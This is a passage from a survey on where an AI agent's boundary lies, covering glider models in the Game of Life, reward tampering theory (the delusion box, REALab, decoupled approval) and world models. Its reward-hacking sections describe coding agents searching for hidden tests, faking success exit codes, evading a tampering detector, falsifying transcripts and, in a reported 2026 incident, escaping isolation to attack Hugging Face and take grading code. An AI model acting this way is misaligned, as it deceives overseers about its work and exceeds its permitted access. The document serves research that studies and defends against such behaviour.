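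On the causal account, whether the memory file is part of the agent depends on the time span. The running context can hold what the system learns during one session, but once the harness clears that context, only the file preserves it. An experimenter might change what a command does on Monday and check on Tuesday whether the system has switched to a different command. With frozen weights, only a system that includes the file could pass this test.

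The functional account leaves open whether the harness and the user are part of the agent. A definition can settle the question. Dong and colleagues, for example, define the agent to include the harness but not the people around it. Determining whether a harness does any of the agent's thinking would still require an argument about the harness's role.

The accounts come closest to agreement on the repository and the test script, which four of them place outside the agent. Their reasons differ, though, and some could easily stop applying. The blanket account excludes the repository only because other programmers edit it. The functional account excludes it because the agent's job is to find out what is wrong with it, so the agent can't simply trust what it reads there. The accounts can also yield different numbers of agents, since some methods merge agents that interact or share a goal.

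### The edge of a glider

In a toy world such as the Game of Life, the grid that Orseau and Ring used, researchers can check a proposed boundary against a complete record of what depends on what. Nobody can do this with a real computer. At each step in the Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five on cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

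*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) treats the glider as a very simple model of a living thing. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela define living systems by autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going. The glider's five on cells can keep it going only if all the other cells next to them are off. Beer therefore includes those off cells in the glider as its boundary. This gives a glider of 22 cells, 5 on and 17 off. It has two basic shapes, a wedge and a rocket, each of which can face four ways and has a mirror image, so there are 16 possible states.

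The argument gives a good reason to include the off cells but doesn't clearly show where to stop. Another 24 cells surround the glider, and Beer counts them as environment. For the wedge to move on as usual, seven of these cells must also be off, six can be on or off, and the other eleven are restricted to certain patterns. The glider's survival therefore depends on cells on both sides of the boundary, which Beer sets by definition.

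Beer then tried every possible arrangement of the 24 surrounding cells, 2²⁴ or 16,777,216, in an otherwise empty grid. The wedge survives the next step in 72,440 arrangements and the rocket in 22,496. The arrangements a glider can survive fall into six classes, based on how they change it. In two of the classes, the glider moves on as it would in an empty grid, and in the others it turns or reverses direction. All arrangements in a class have the same effect on the glider.

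The number of classes depends on how we describe the glider. The direction a glider faces matters to someone watching the grid, but nothing inside the glider registers it. If we ignore direction and mirror images, the 16 states shrink to two and the six classes to four. Beer also follows Maturana and Varela in holding that a unified thing arises from a distinction that a community of observers makes, rather than being simply given.

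In a later study, *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul remove some of the observer's choices. They begin with a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links that show which processes make others possible. The network doesn't give the processes' positions, so an algorithm fits them together like a jigsaw puzzle. It recovers the 16 states and the same six classes that Beer had found by trying every arrangement. Beer and colleagues then work out the limits of the glider's survival, taking in a second ring of surrounding cells. Of all the arrangements that contain a central glider, only about 0.13% still contain one at the next step.

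This is the best case so far for a boundary that follows from how a thing works. But the network came from studying a pattern already recognised as a glider, so the algorithm reconstructed the glider's shape but did not have to find it. Beer and colleagues also concede that their result is "still partially observer dependent". They count a glider as destroyed if its organisation breaks down at all. If they counted it as surviving when it reassembled itself straight away, its limits would be different.

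Self-production doesn't single out agents either. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that two other patterns satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions. One is the block, a square of four cells that never changes, which few people would call an agent.

### Searching for entities without a starting point

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) tries to identify entities without first picking one out. It defines an entity as a pattern of particular values in particular places at particular times. Biehl rejects fixed sets of variables partly for Eisenstat's reason, that agents move, and partly because a glider may not exist at all if the grid starts differently. Friston's primordial soup lacks the link across time that a pattern provides, because nothing explains why the organism at one moment is the same as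 the organism at the next.

In Biehl's definition, a pattern is an entity if each part of it makes the rest more likely. To test a pattern x, we divide it into parts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and compare the probability of the whole with what it would be if the parts were independent:

log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₙ))]

We then repeat this for every possible way of dividing the pattern. The lowest result is the pattern's score, and the pattern is an entity if the score is above zero.

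One of Biehl's two test worlds has only two bits, a top one and a bottom one. Each starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps its value for three steps. The pattern in which the top bit is 1 at all three steps has a probability of ½. Dividing it into two parts gives log₂[½ / (½ × ½)] = 1 bit, and dividing it into three gives log₂[½ / (½ × ½ × ½)] = 2 bits, so its score is the smaller value, 1 bit. A pattern in which both bits are 1 at the first step has a probability of ¼, which equals ½ × ½, so its score is 0. The measure correctly separates the two bits without anyone having to specify the boundary between them.

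It also picks out too many entities. The top bit's values at steps 1 and 2 form an entity, as do its values at steps 2 and 3, and at steps 1 and 3. Each possible history of this world therefore contains eight entities, four for each bit. Most of them overlap, and the two made up of values at steps 1 and 3 disappear at step 2 and then come back.

In the other test world, the pair of bits stays the same 97% of the time and changes to each of the other three combinations 1% of the time. The entities' scores range from 0.014 to 0.971 bits, and some entities move from one bit to the other, as a travelling agent must. But the entities still overlap, so there is no unique answer to what an entity perceives. The answer depends on which alternative entities we compare it with. One apparent action also seemed to be just noise.

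Biehl's method therefore finds entities without anyone specifying them in advance, but someone still has to choose among them. Biehl suggests taking the lowest-scoring division of the whole history and keeping only its entities, which would prevent overlaps, but leaves this for future work. The search is also impractical for anything large. There are 203 ways to divide the six values in one history of the two-bit world, but about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to divide the glider's 22 cells at a single step. Entities also needn't be agents. Soap bubbles qualify as entities, and the thesis doesn't define what it means for an entity to have a goal.

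### An automaton inside a larger computation

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead begin with an agent and prove that it can exist inside a world with no built-in division between agent and environment. The world must be able to carry out any algorithm, and each place in it must follow the same local rule. The Game of Life meets both requirements.

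The agent is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, implemented in some of the world's cells. It consists of input cells X, output cells Y, internal cells Θ, a policy that turns the input and internal state into an output, and a rule that updates the internal state. Its boundary over k steps, bᵏ(Θ), is the set of other cells that, together with Θ, determine the state of Θ k steps later. In the Game of Life, the boundary of a single cell has 8 cells for one step and 24 for two, because influence can travel one cell per step.

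The central condition is that, for some k, the boundary contains exactly the input cells:

bᵏ(Θ) = X

Nothing else outside Θ can then affect its state over those k steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton follows a policy with memory in an environment it can only partly observe. So the standard loop of reinforcement learning can hold exactly for an embedded agent, as long as the rest of the world affects the agent's internal state only through its inputs. The agent is still smaller than its world. Θ has finitely many states, so however large the automaton is, there is some behaviour it can't produce.

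This proof doesn't help us find agents, because it starts with cells that someone has already labelled as inputs, outputs and internal state. The boundary condition is also easy to satisfy. In a world with local rules, every finite block of cells has a boundary, so we could take an empty patch of the grid and call the surrounding cells its inputs. Pearson's empty disks raise the same difficulty for blankets. Lewandowski and colleagues use the Game of Life only to show that suitable worlds exist, and they don't suggest programming an agent in it.

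Another part of their work might help to rule out empty patches. They define an agent's interactivity as

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, and the second term allows the program to use the past record. A patch that stays empty scores about zero because its future is simple. A patch of random noise also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A system that learns complicated behaviour from experience can score higher. Lewandowski and colleagues use interactivity to study learning that never stops. They estimate K from prediction errors because it can't be calculated exactly in most cases. Using interactivity to rank candidate boundaries would be new.

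### What would be evidence of a real boundary

Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they could easily have disagreed. There are 128 (2⁷) ways to sort the coding agent's seven parts into inside and outside, so two random sortings would match on average once in 128 tries. Chance agreement is much less likely in larger systems. Beck and Ramstead note that the number of Markov blankets grows combinatorially with the number of components. They add that finding the blankets is NP-hard even if they never move, so no known method is fast in every case. Practical methods therefore rely on shortcuts, and two methods may agree because they use the same one.

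The two ways of deriving the glider's states agree exactly, but both start from the glider as Beer had already identified it. A stronger test would apply Biehl's measure to the whole grid and see whether it picked out the same 22 cells. Biehl suggests that gliders may be entities by this measure, but the thesis tests only the two small worlds.

A real boundary should also stay the same when someone chooses different variables to describe the system. The glider does fairly well on this test, because ignoring its direction changes the number of classes it can distinguish but leaves the same 22 cells inside. The blanket account of the coding agent does worse, because adding records from other models changes whether the weights fall inside the boundary. A researcher could run a similar check by describing the agent's text as tokens, lines, and whole messages, and seeing whether the same parts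 fall inside each time.

Finally, a good boundary should improve predictions. If we know which of 16 states a glider is in and which of six classes its surroundings belong to, we can predict its next state from a short table. An arbitrary patch of 22 cells has 2²², or more than four million, possible states, and there is no reason to expect such a table for it. This is an advantage, although Beer defined the classes by their effects on the glider, so making the table already required working out some of those effects.

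For the coding agent, the equivalent test is to move different combinations of parts to a new setting and see which habits persist. Suppose an agent always runs the tests before it edits anything. If the habit persists when only the weights are moved to a different harness, the weights are enough to predict it. If it persists only when the memory file is moved too, a boundary that includes the file gives better predictions.

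Experiments on harnesses suggest that the answer will vary. In Liu and Han's study, changing the harness usually made no more difference than rerunning the same one, so the weights may be enough to predict success on those tasks. In Lewis's study, which used a small context window, predictions that left out the harness would have been much worse.

### Different boundaries for different purposes

A pluralist would expect this variation, because on this view different boundaries suit different purposes and it is a mistake to look for a single correct one. Someone comparing models on a benchmark may need to consider only the weights. An engineer tracing a leaked password has to include every process that could have read it, including the harness. A user who wants the same assistant back after moving to another service will care most about the memory file.

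Pluralists agree with much of the view that the boundary is just a modeller's choice. They hold that the questions of where the agent ends and how many agents are running on a server have no answer until someone specifies a purpose. But they also accept that a boundary can be wrong for its purpose, which gives some support to people who believe in real boundaries. For example, anyone who predicts a glider's path from its five on cells alone will go wrong as soon as something turns on one of the 17 off cells.

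Pluralists also have to keep to one boundary throughout an argument. Suppose an evaluator tests the weights on their own, finds that they retain nothing between sessions, and concludes that the product has no lasting memory. The test may be sound, but the conclusion is about the product, a larger system that includes the memory file.

Someone who believes in real boundaries can reply that different purposes often lead to the same one. A doctor, a tailor and a census taker would all draw a person's boundary at roughly the skin, because a person's parts stay together. The coding agent's parts don't have to, since engineers can put the same weights in a new harness or give the same memory file to a new model. If a company sold a robot with its model, harness and memory sealed inside, most purposes might again lead to the same boundary.

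## Whether reward lies inside or outside the agent

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent instead edits the test script so that every test passes, which raises its score but leaves the bug in place. Most people would call this reward tampering, because the agent changed the measurement instead of doing the task. Describing what went wrong requires distinguishing the reward the agent receives from the reward its user intended, but the standard model of reinforcement learning has only one reward.

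### Why the standard loop cannot describe tampering

In the standard loop, reward comes from outside the agent by convention, and the number the agent receives is correct by definition. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. A modeller could include the test script in the environment's state and add an action that edits it. But if the edit led to a higher reward, it would count in the model as an excellent way to do the task.

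Kumar and colleagues point out that reward in this model both defines how well the agent has done and provides the signal from which it learns. The person who sets the task decides what counts as doing well, but the learning signal comes from a physical process, such as a program or a person filling in a form. An agent in the same world may be able to influence that process.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) also conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the standard model alone is not enough to identify tampering with a reward function. Someone must first specify which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it is supposed to work. For example, a test script measures a repair only if the agent does not alter the script. They add that researchers often count the reward process as part of the agent, so tampering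 is one of the problems that arise when an agent is part of its environment.

Reward hacking is a broader term than reward tampering and covers any means of getting unintended reward. An agent that finds a gap in the tests and writes code to exploit it is hacking its reward, but it isn't tampering unless it changes the tests or the information they receive.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. If oᵉₜ is what the rest of the environment sends at step t, the agent receives

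oₜ = d(aₜ, oᵉₜ)

The function d is the box's program. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it as part of any action. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that differ mainly in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Reward | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that satisfy its goal | Produces those observations |
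| Prediction seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

The knowledge seeker differs from the others because the box would hide the very things it wants to learn about.

For the reinforcement learner, Ring and Orseau calculate how confident it must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be its probability that there is a box, and let r̄ be the reward it would expect without using the box in a world that has one. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). The first quantity is larger when

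P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%.

The reinforcement learner needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately. The goal seeker and prediction seeker have to replace their real observations, so they no longer receive information about the world.

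Ring and Orseau show that an agent that gives itself maximum reward is not necessarily harmless. They let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the agent's program is a "simpleton" program that always receives a reward of 0. Once an agent has programmed the box to give it maximum reward, it can lose reward only by losing its code, so the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to survive. They expect something similar in more realistic cases.

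Ring and Orseau place the box in the environment, although the agent has complete control over the box's program. Sutton and Barto's rule assigns to the environment anything the agent can't change arbitrarily, so it gives no reason to put the box there. A modeller could just as well treat the box as one of the agent's sense organs, in which case the agent would have chosen to hallucinate and left its environment unchanged.

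Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy in 2012: calculating an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. An agent that wanted diamonds would then gain nothing by showing itself pictures of them, provided it knew they were pictures. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler and more serious problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

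### Tampering with the function or with its inputs

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into two kinds. Reward function tampering changes the program that turns information into a reward, as when a coding agent edits its test script. Input tampering falsifies the information the program receives, as when the agent alters a log file that the script reads.

Their main example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

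Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so θ_diamond should be +1 and θ_rock should be −1, but the values start out swapped by mistake. Visiting the user's square corrects both values, and the agent can also flip either one by stepping on that value's square. With one diamond and two rocks, an agent that makes both values +1 and delivers everything receives 1 + 2 = 3 per step, but the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to the user.

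Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with four designs that avoid the problem in different ways.

| Design | What the agent tries to increase | What the best agent does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whatever reward it will receive | Makes both values +1 and delivers rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, expecting changes | Future results as scored by today's function | Avoids the user and delivers rocks |
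| Current function, ignoring changes | The same, but it plans as if today's function will guide all its later actions | Leaves the values alone, doesn't avoid the user, and delivers diamonds |
| Direct learning | The reward the user intends, inferred from what the user does | Visits the user, then delivers diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | The function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and delivers diamonds |

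The agent that expects changes to its reward function gains nothing from a false reward, but it protects its present goal even though that goal is a mistake. If it let the user correct the function, it would later remove the rocks it had delivered. The agent that ignores changes has no reason to prevent the correction. Which design is better depends on whether accidental damage to the reward function is a greater danger than an agent that resists correction.

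The guarantees for the two designs that use the current function rest on assumptions about what the function can affect:

- The function is private, so it influences the world only through the agent's actions.
- It scores states of the world, and doesn't score later versions of itself.
- It carries no information about how the world works. Only the agent that expects changes needs this assumption.

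Violating any of them can bring the incentive back. For example, if other agents can read the function, an agent may want to rewrite it to persuade them that it will cooperate.

The privacy assumption puts a boundary around the reward function that a coding agent's test script usually lacks. Other programmers read the script and run it on their own work, so editing it changes what they do. The agent could therefore have a reason to edit the script even if it ignored the effect on its own score.

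The designs that learn what the user wants have further requirements. In direct learning, the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relationship from experience. The counterfactual design requires the user's way of making corrections to be the same in the real and imagined cases. Everitt and colleagues note that these agents have an incentive to seek information about the user's preferences, and that an agent might get it by forceful interrogation.

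One example of input tampering is an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The camera still works properly, since it shows whatever is in front of it, but the relationship between the image and the real diamonds has changed. Some changes in this relationship are harmless, such as those caused by turning the camera, so someone has to specify which changes are acceptable.

One solution is to reward the agent only if its entire history of actions matches a policy known to work. In the taped-lens grid, that policy is to move one step up, move one step right, and then stop. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. The other solution develops Hibbard's idea by calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that ignores future changes to its predictive model has no reason to tamper with that model,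 as long as the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

A reward function that scores the agent's beliefs takes its input from inside the agent and has to interpret that input correctly. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the old format would then encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent's beliefs must also track progress on the task, so its observations must sometimes reveal that progress.

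### Reward stored in two blocks

Kumar and colleagues extend the standard model to include tampering, and call the result a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action Aₜ and can also send a query Kₜ, such as a question about how good some action would be. The reply passes through two functions:

Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ)

D̃ₜ₊₁ = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁)

δ is the feedback function, which gives the true reply, D. The corruption function, c, turns it into D̃, the reply that the agent receives. The state of the world can affect c, and the agent's actions can affect the state. A separate function, r, defines the intended task and measures the agent's performance, but the agent never has to see it. Corruption is the difference between D̃ and D.

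REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world built on this model. An agent moves around collecting apples. Its reward is stored as the distance between two ordinary blocks, called the base and the offset, rather than reported through a protected channel, and the agent can push or carry the blocks.

Suppose the base is at position 0. To record a reward of 1, the system places the offset block at position 1, and the agent reads the distance as 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 6, it reads a reward of 6, but the system corrects the block's position when it next records a reward. If the agent instead pushes the base to −5, it also reads 6, and every later reading is 5 too high because the system always places the offset block relative to the base's original position.

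In this model, changing a reward function is equivalent to falsifying its output if the agent receives the same feedback. The distinction between function tampering and input tampering still matters to a designer because the remedies differ.

Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to keep the feedback working. For example, an agent may bump into a block that affects its feedback while on its way to an apple. They therefore recommend comparing an agent's feedback corruption and task performance with a baseline agent's.

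### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a learning method for agents that can corrupt any feedback they receive. The agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of an action. Because the rating already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, the agent tries to choose the action with the highest approval at each step and doesn't add up future ratings.

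Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its rating. Working deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary learning, the agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken. That rating is 1 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so the agent learns to tamper.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other. It learns only from that rating.

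| | The agent works | The agent tampers | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating received for a query about working | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Rating received for a query about tampering | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Tampering raises both averages by the same amount, so working keeps its true advantage of 1. This holds however often the agent tampers.

One version of the method uses policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters θ in proportion to the rating:

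θ ← θ + α × D̃ × ∇ log π(k | s)

Here α is the size of the adjustment and k is the query. Suppose θ is a single number, and increasing it makes work more likely. If both actions currently have a probability of ½, the gradient is +½ for work and −½ for tampering. Leaving out α, the average adjustment in ordinary learning is ½ × 1 × ½ − ½ × 5 × ½ = −1, which makes tampering more likely. With decoupling, it is ½ × 3.5 × ½ − ½ × 2.5 × ½ = +0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on ratings.

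The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions might raise only their own ratings. A coding agent might persuade its supervisor that editing tests is good practice. If tampering adds 5 only to the ratings of queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability t, the average ratings are 1 for work and 5t for tampering. Learning then favours work only while t is below 0.2. This fits their suggestion that a weaker guarantee might hold if such actions are rare enough at each step.

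No method can work for every kind of corruption. If the agent received the same rating whatever the supervisor thought, it would have nothing to learn from. The method also requires accurate approval, which may be harder to give for actions that the supervisor never sees carried out.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab in 2020. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. The best strategy was to collect the small apples, stand on a sensor to open the door, and then take the large one. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded and received feedback ever differed by more than 10.

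| Method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

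Q-learning estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. Moving the blocks could not increase the reward of the learner with a secure reward, so its 6% roughly measures accidents. With policy gradients, decoupled approval matched that figure.

Approval alone accounted for most of the improvement. An agent that learned from ordinary approval didn't plan trips to the blocks, but it tampered with them when collecting apples brought it close. Decoupling helped mainly in those cases.

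The agent learned to get around the tampering detector by spinning between the blocks and moving each one a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

Nearly all these results come from two training runs per method, and the "supervisor" was a neural network trained on the true rewards. They show that the method can work in a simulated world, but the experiments didn't include human supervisors.

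### Reward hacking in language models

Newer evidence comes from language models that learn to program by trying to pass automated tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave such models unseen problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answers anyway. The attempts ranged from checking the repository's history for a published fix to searching the whole file system for a newer copy of the program or hidden tests. Attempts were more common on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. Gui interprets this behavior as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

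When answers are available, models may copy them very often, as some did in Liu and Han's early runs. Copying a published fix is reward hacking but not reward tampering, because it leaves the tests unchanged.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes hacks that interfere with the testing process. The researchers gave small open models hard competition problems, with at most ten tests per problem. In one hack, the submitted program exits with a code that signals success. Another uses a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that their automatic criterion had labelled as hacks, 200 of each kind, and confirmed them all. This is good evidence that the criterion rarely mislabels legitimate submissions as hacks, but it doesn't show how many hacks it misses.

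Reported cheating rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides confirmed cheats by solutions that pass the visible tests. If a model produces 100 solutions, 40 pass and 10 of those are confirmed cheats, its rate is 25%. Dividing by all 100 would give 10%, and would make a model that failed every test look honest. An honest mistake can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so the study doesn't count that result alone as cheating.

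*Incident-Arena* (2026) separates attempts from successes. An AI judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores of at least 0.3 count as attempts, which include looking for solution files and mostly don't affect the result. Scores of at least 0.85 count as exploits, in which the agent typically has a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. An exploit counts as successful only if the agent also receives the reward. In an earlier version of the tasks, one agent managed to run its own commands on the grading machine, which would ordinarily be considered outside the agent.

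### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation during a test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

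Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found another way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had done it. They therefore looked for ways to alter the transcripts, the software they were supposed to attack, or the grading itself. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified records, all on a small scale.

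The agents were wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer never checked how they had obtained the answer, so this effort did not improve their scores. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams describe the real routes by which an agent can increase its reward. A correct diagram of this evaluation would have shown no route through the transcripts, so predicting what the agents did would have required a diagram of what they believed.

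OpenAI also reports that agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. On July 19, five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

An evaluation normally produces a score for researchers and doesn't update the model's weights, so the agents were probably not learning from the scores they were trying to raise. Their training is a better explanation. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex cheating, including searches for evaluation code, and that such cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour.

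In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the production ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. If the agent's boundary is drawn around the weights, then its tendency to tamper depends partly on things outside the agent.

### What each account counts as tampering

If the modeller chooses where to draw the boundary, that choice determines whether editing the test script changes the agent or its environment, but not whether the edit was wrong. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, for example, describes a method in which changing the evaluator is part of the task. A user who asked only for a bug fix would object to the same edit, wherever the modeller drew the boundary.

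Markov blankets also fail to identify tampering with a reward function. A coding agent that tampers by editing a script does so through its tool calls, which belong to its active boundary, so the edit needn't cause any leak. But Critch's version can describe the delusion box. When an agent programs the box, it takes control of features that used to belong to its passive boundary, and these features then fit the active boundary better. A researcher could look for input tampering by measuring this shift, though putting on sunglasses would also cause a small shift.

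The causal account can help establish what an agent is pursuing. Suppose an experimenter makes the tests pass whatever the program does, and gives the agent enough trials to learn this. If the agent stops repairing programs, it was probably working for the score. If it keeps repairing them, it probably values working programs for their own sake. An agent with that goal would have no reason to edit the tests unless the edit helped it repair the program. To represent tampering, a causal graph also needs a variable for the reward rule, such as Everitt and colleagues' θ, that the agent's decision can change.

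On the functional account, whether a test script is part of the agent depends on how the agent uses it. A script that only reports results to the user has no role in the agent's thinking. A script that the agent wrote to check its own ideas is more plausibly part of the agent, and if the agent weakened it, the agent would be doing something like deceiving itself. Otto would do something similar if he falsely wrote in his notebook that he had already visited the museum.

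A transcript may serve as both the model's running context and a scorer's evidence, so a single edit could change the agent's memory and falsify the scorer's input.

Input tampering changes which physical events produce an agent's observations. If a picture of diamonds covers the camera, the agent's observations of diamonds come from the picture. An agent with an accurate bridge hypothesis will know this, but the knowledge won't stop it from tampering if it values the observations themselves. To avoid this, it has to value the real diamonds, as in Hibbard's proposal.

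### Whether moving the boundary changes the incentive

Changing where a model draws the boundary does not change the agent's incentive. In the example with work and tampering, the agent under ordinary learning receives a reward of 1 for working and 5 for tampering, whether the modeller puts the rating process inside the agent or outside it. Jiang's point that a fixed policy has the same expected return under every boundary also applies here, as long as the return is the one the agent actually receives.

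Physically moving the reward process can remove opportunities to tamper, as when an engineer puts the test script on a machine that the agent can't write to. The agent would still receive a higher score if it found a way to change the script, and Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

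With decoupled approval, the blocks in REALab remain in the environment, within the agent's reach, but under the method's assumptions the agent no longer learns to push them. The designs that use the current reward function also work by changing what the agent optimises. Each method needs its own assumptions, such as a private reward function or equal corruption of every query, and an engineer can check those assumptions without deciding whether the reward is part of the agent.

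The label can still matter when an agent reads it. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that it may improve its own tools but must not change the user's files. The instructions would then appear to let the agent edit the test script if they listed the script among the agent's tools, but would forbid the edit if they listed it among the user's files.

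## How an agent should model itself

An agent that plans has to predict the results of its actions. If the agent is part of its world, those results can include changes to its own memory, code and later choices. For example, a coding agent that deletes its memory file will work differently afterward. An agent's designers therefore have to decide how much of the agent its model of the world should include.

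### The environment, the agent or both

A model can predict how the environment responds to actions, how the agent responds to observations, or what the two will do together. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define all three exactly. Each definition starts from a history, meaning the actions and observations so far, and treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. The predictions are:

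- Environment model: P(future observations | history, future actions), for every possible sequence of future actions
- Agent model: P(future actions | history, future observations), for every possible sequence of future observations
- Joint model: P(future actions and observations | history)

Each model is the smallest one that makes its own predictions perfectly, so it leaves out everything those predictions don't need. Suppose a coding agent always runs the tests before it publishes a change.

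| Model | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What would happen if the agent published without testing | The agent's habit of testing first |
| Agent | What the agent would do after any test result, including results that never occur | How likely each test result is |
| Joint | The sequences of actions and results that can really occur | What would follow from actions the agent never takes |

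The joint model can be far smaller than the environment model. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, restated here with a coin, the agent cannot see a coin in its environment. It can have the coin tossed again or leave it alone, and after either action it gets a reading of heads or tails. If readings are wrong 10% of the time, one reading of heads after a toss makes heads 90% likely. If the agent then leaves the coin alone, a second reading of heads raises this to 98.8%, and a third to 99.9%. An agent could leave the coin alone for any number of steps, so a complete environment model needs infinitely many states to keep track of the evidence.

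Now suppose that after each toss, the agent always leaves the coin alone once or twice before having it tossed again. It never gets more than three readings of the same toss, and the joint model needs only five states. An environment model that covers only the actions this agent would take needs six, including one for actions the agent would never take. Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint model always determines this restricted environment model.

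An agent that learns only from its own experience may end up with the restricted model. Its predictions will be accurate until it considers doing something new. Planning means comparing actions, most of which the agent won't take, so it requires more information about the environment than a joint model contains. The joint model is enough for forecasting what a deployed agent will do. The distinction also matters to researchers who look for world models inside neural networks, since a network's internal state could belong to any of the three.

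### Predicting actions and percepts as one sequence

Standard AIXI models only its environment and takes its own actions as given. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, suggests having the agent predict its actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that prints the whole history of actions and percepts, where a percept is an observation together with a reward.

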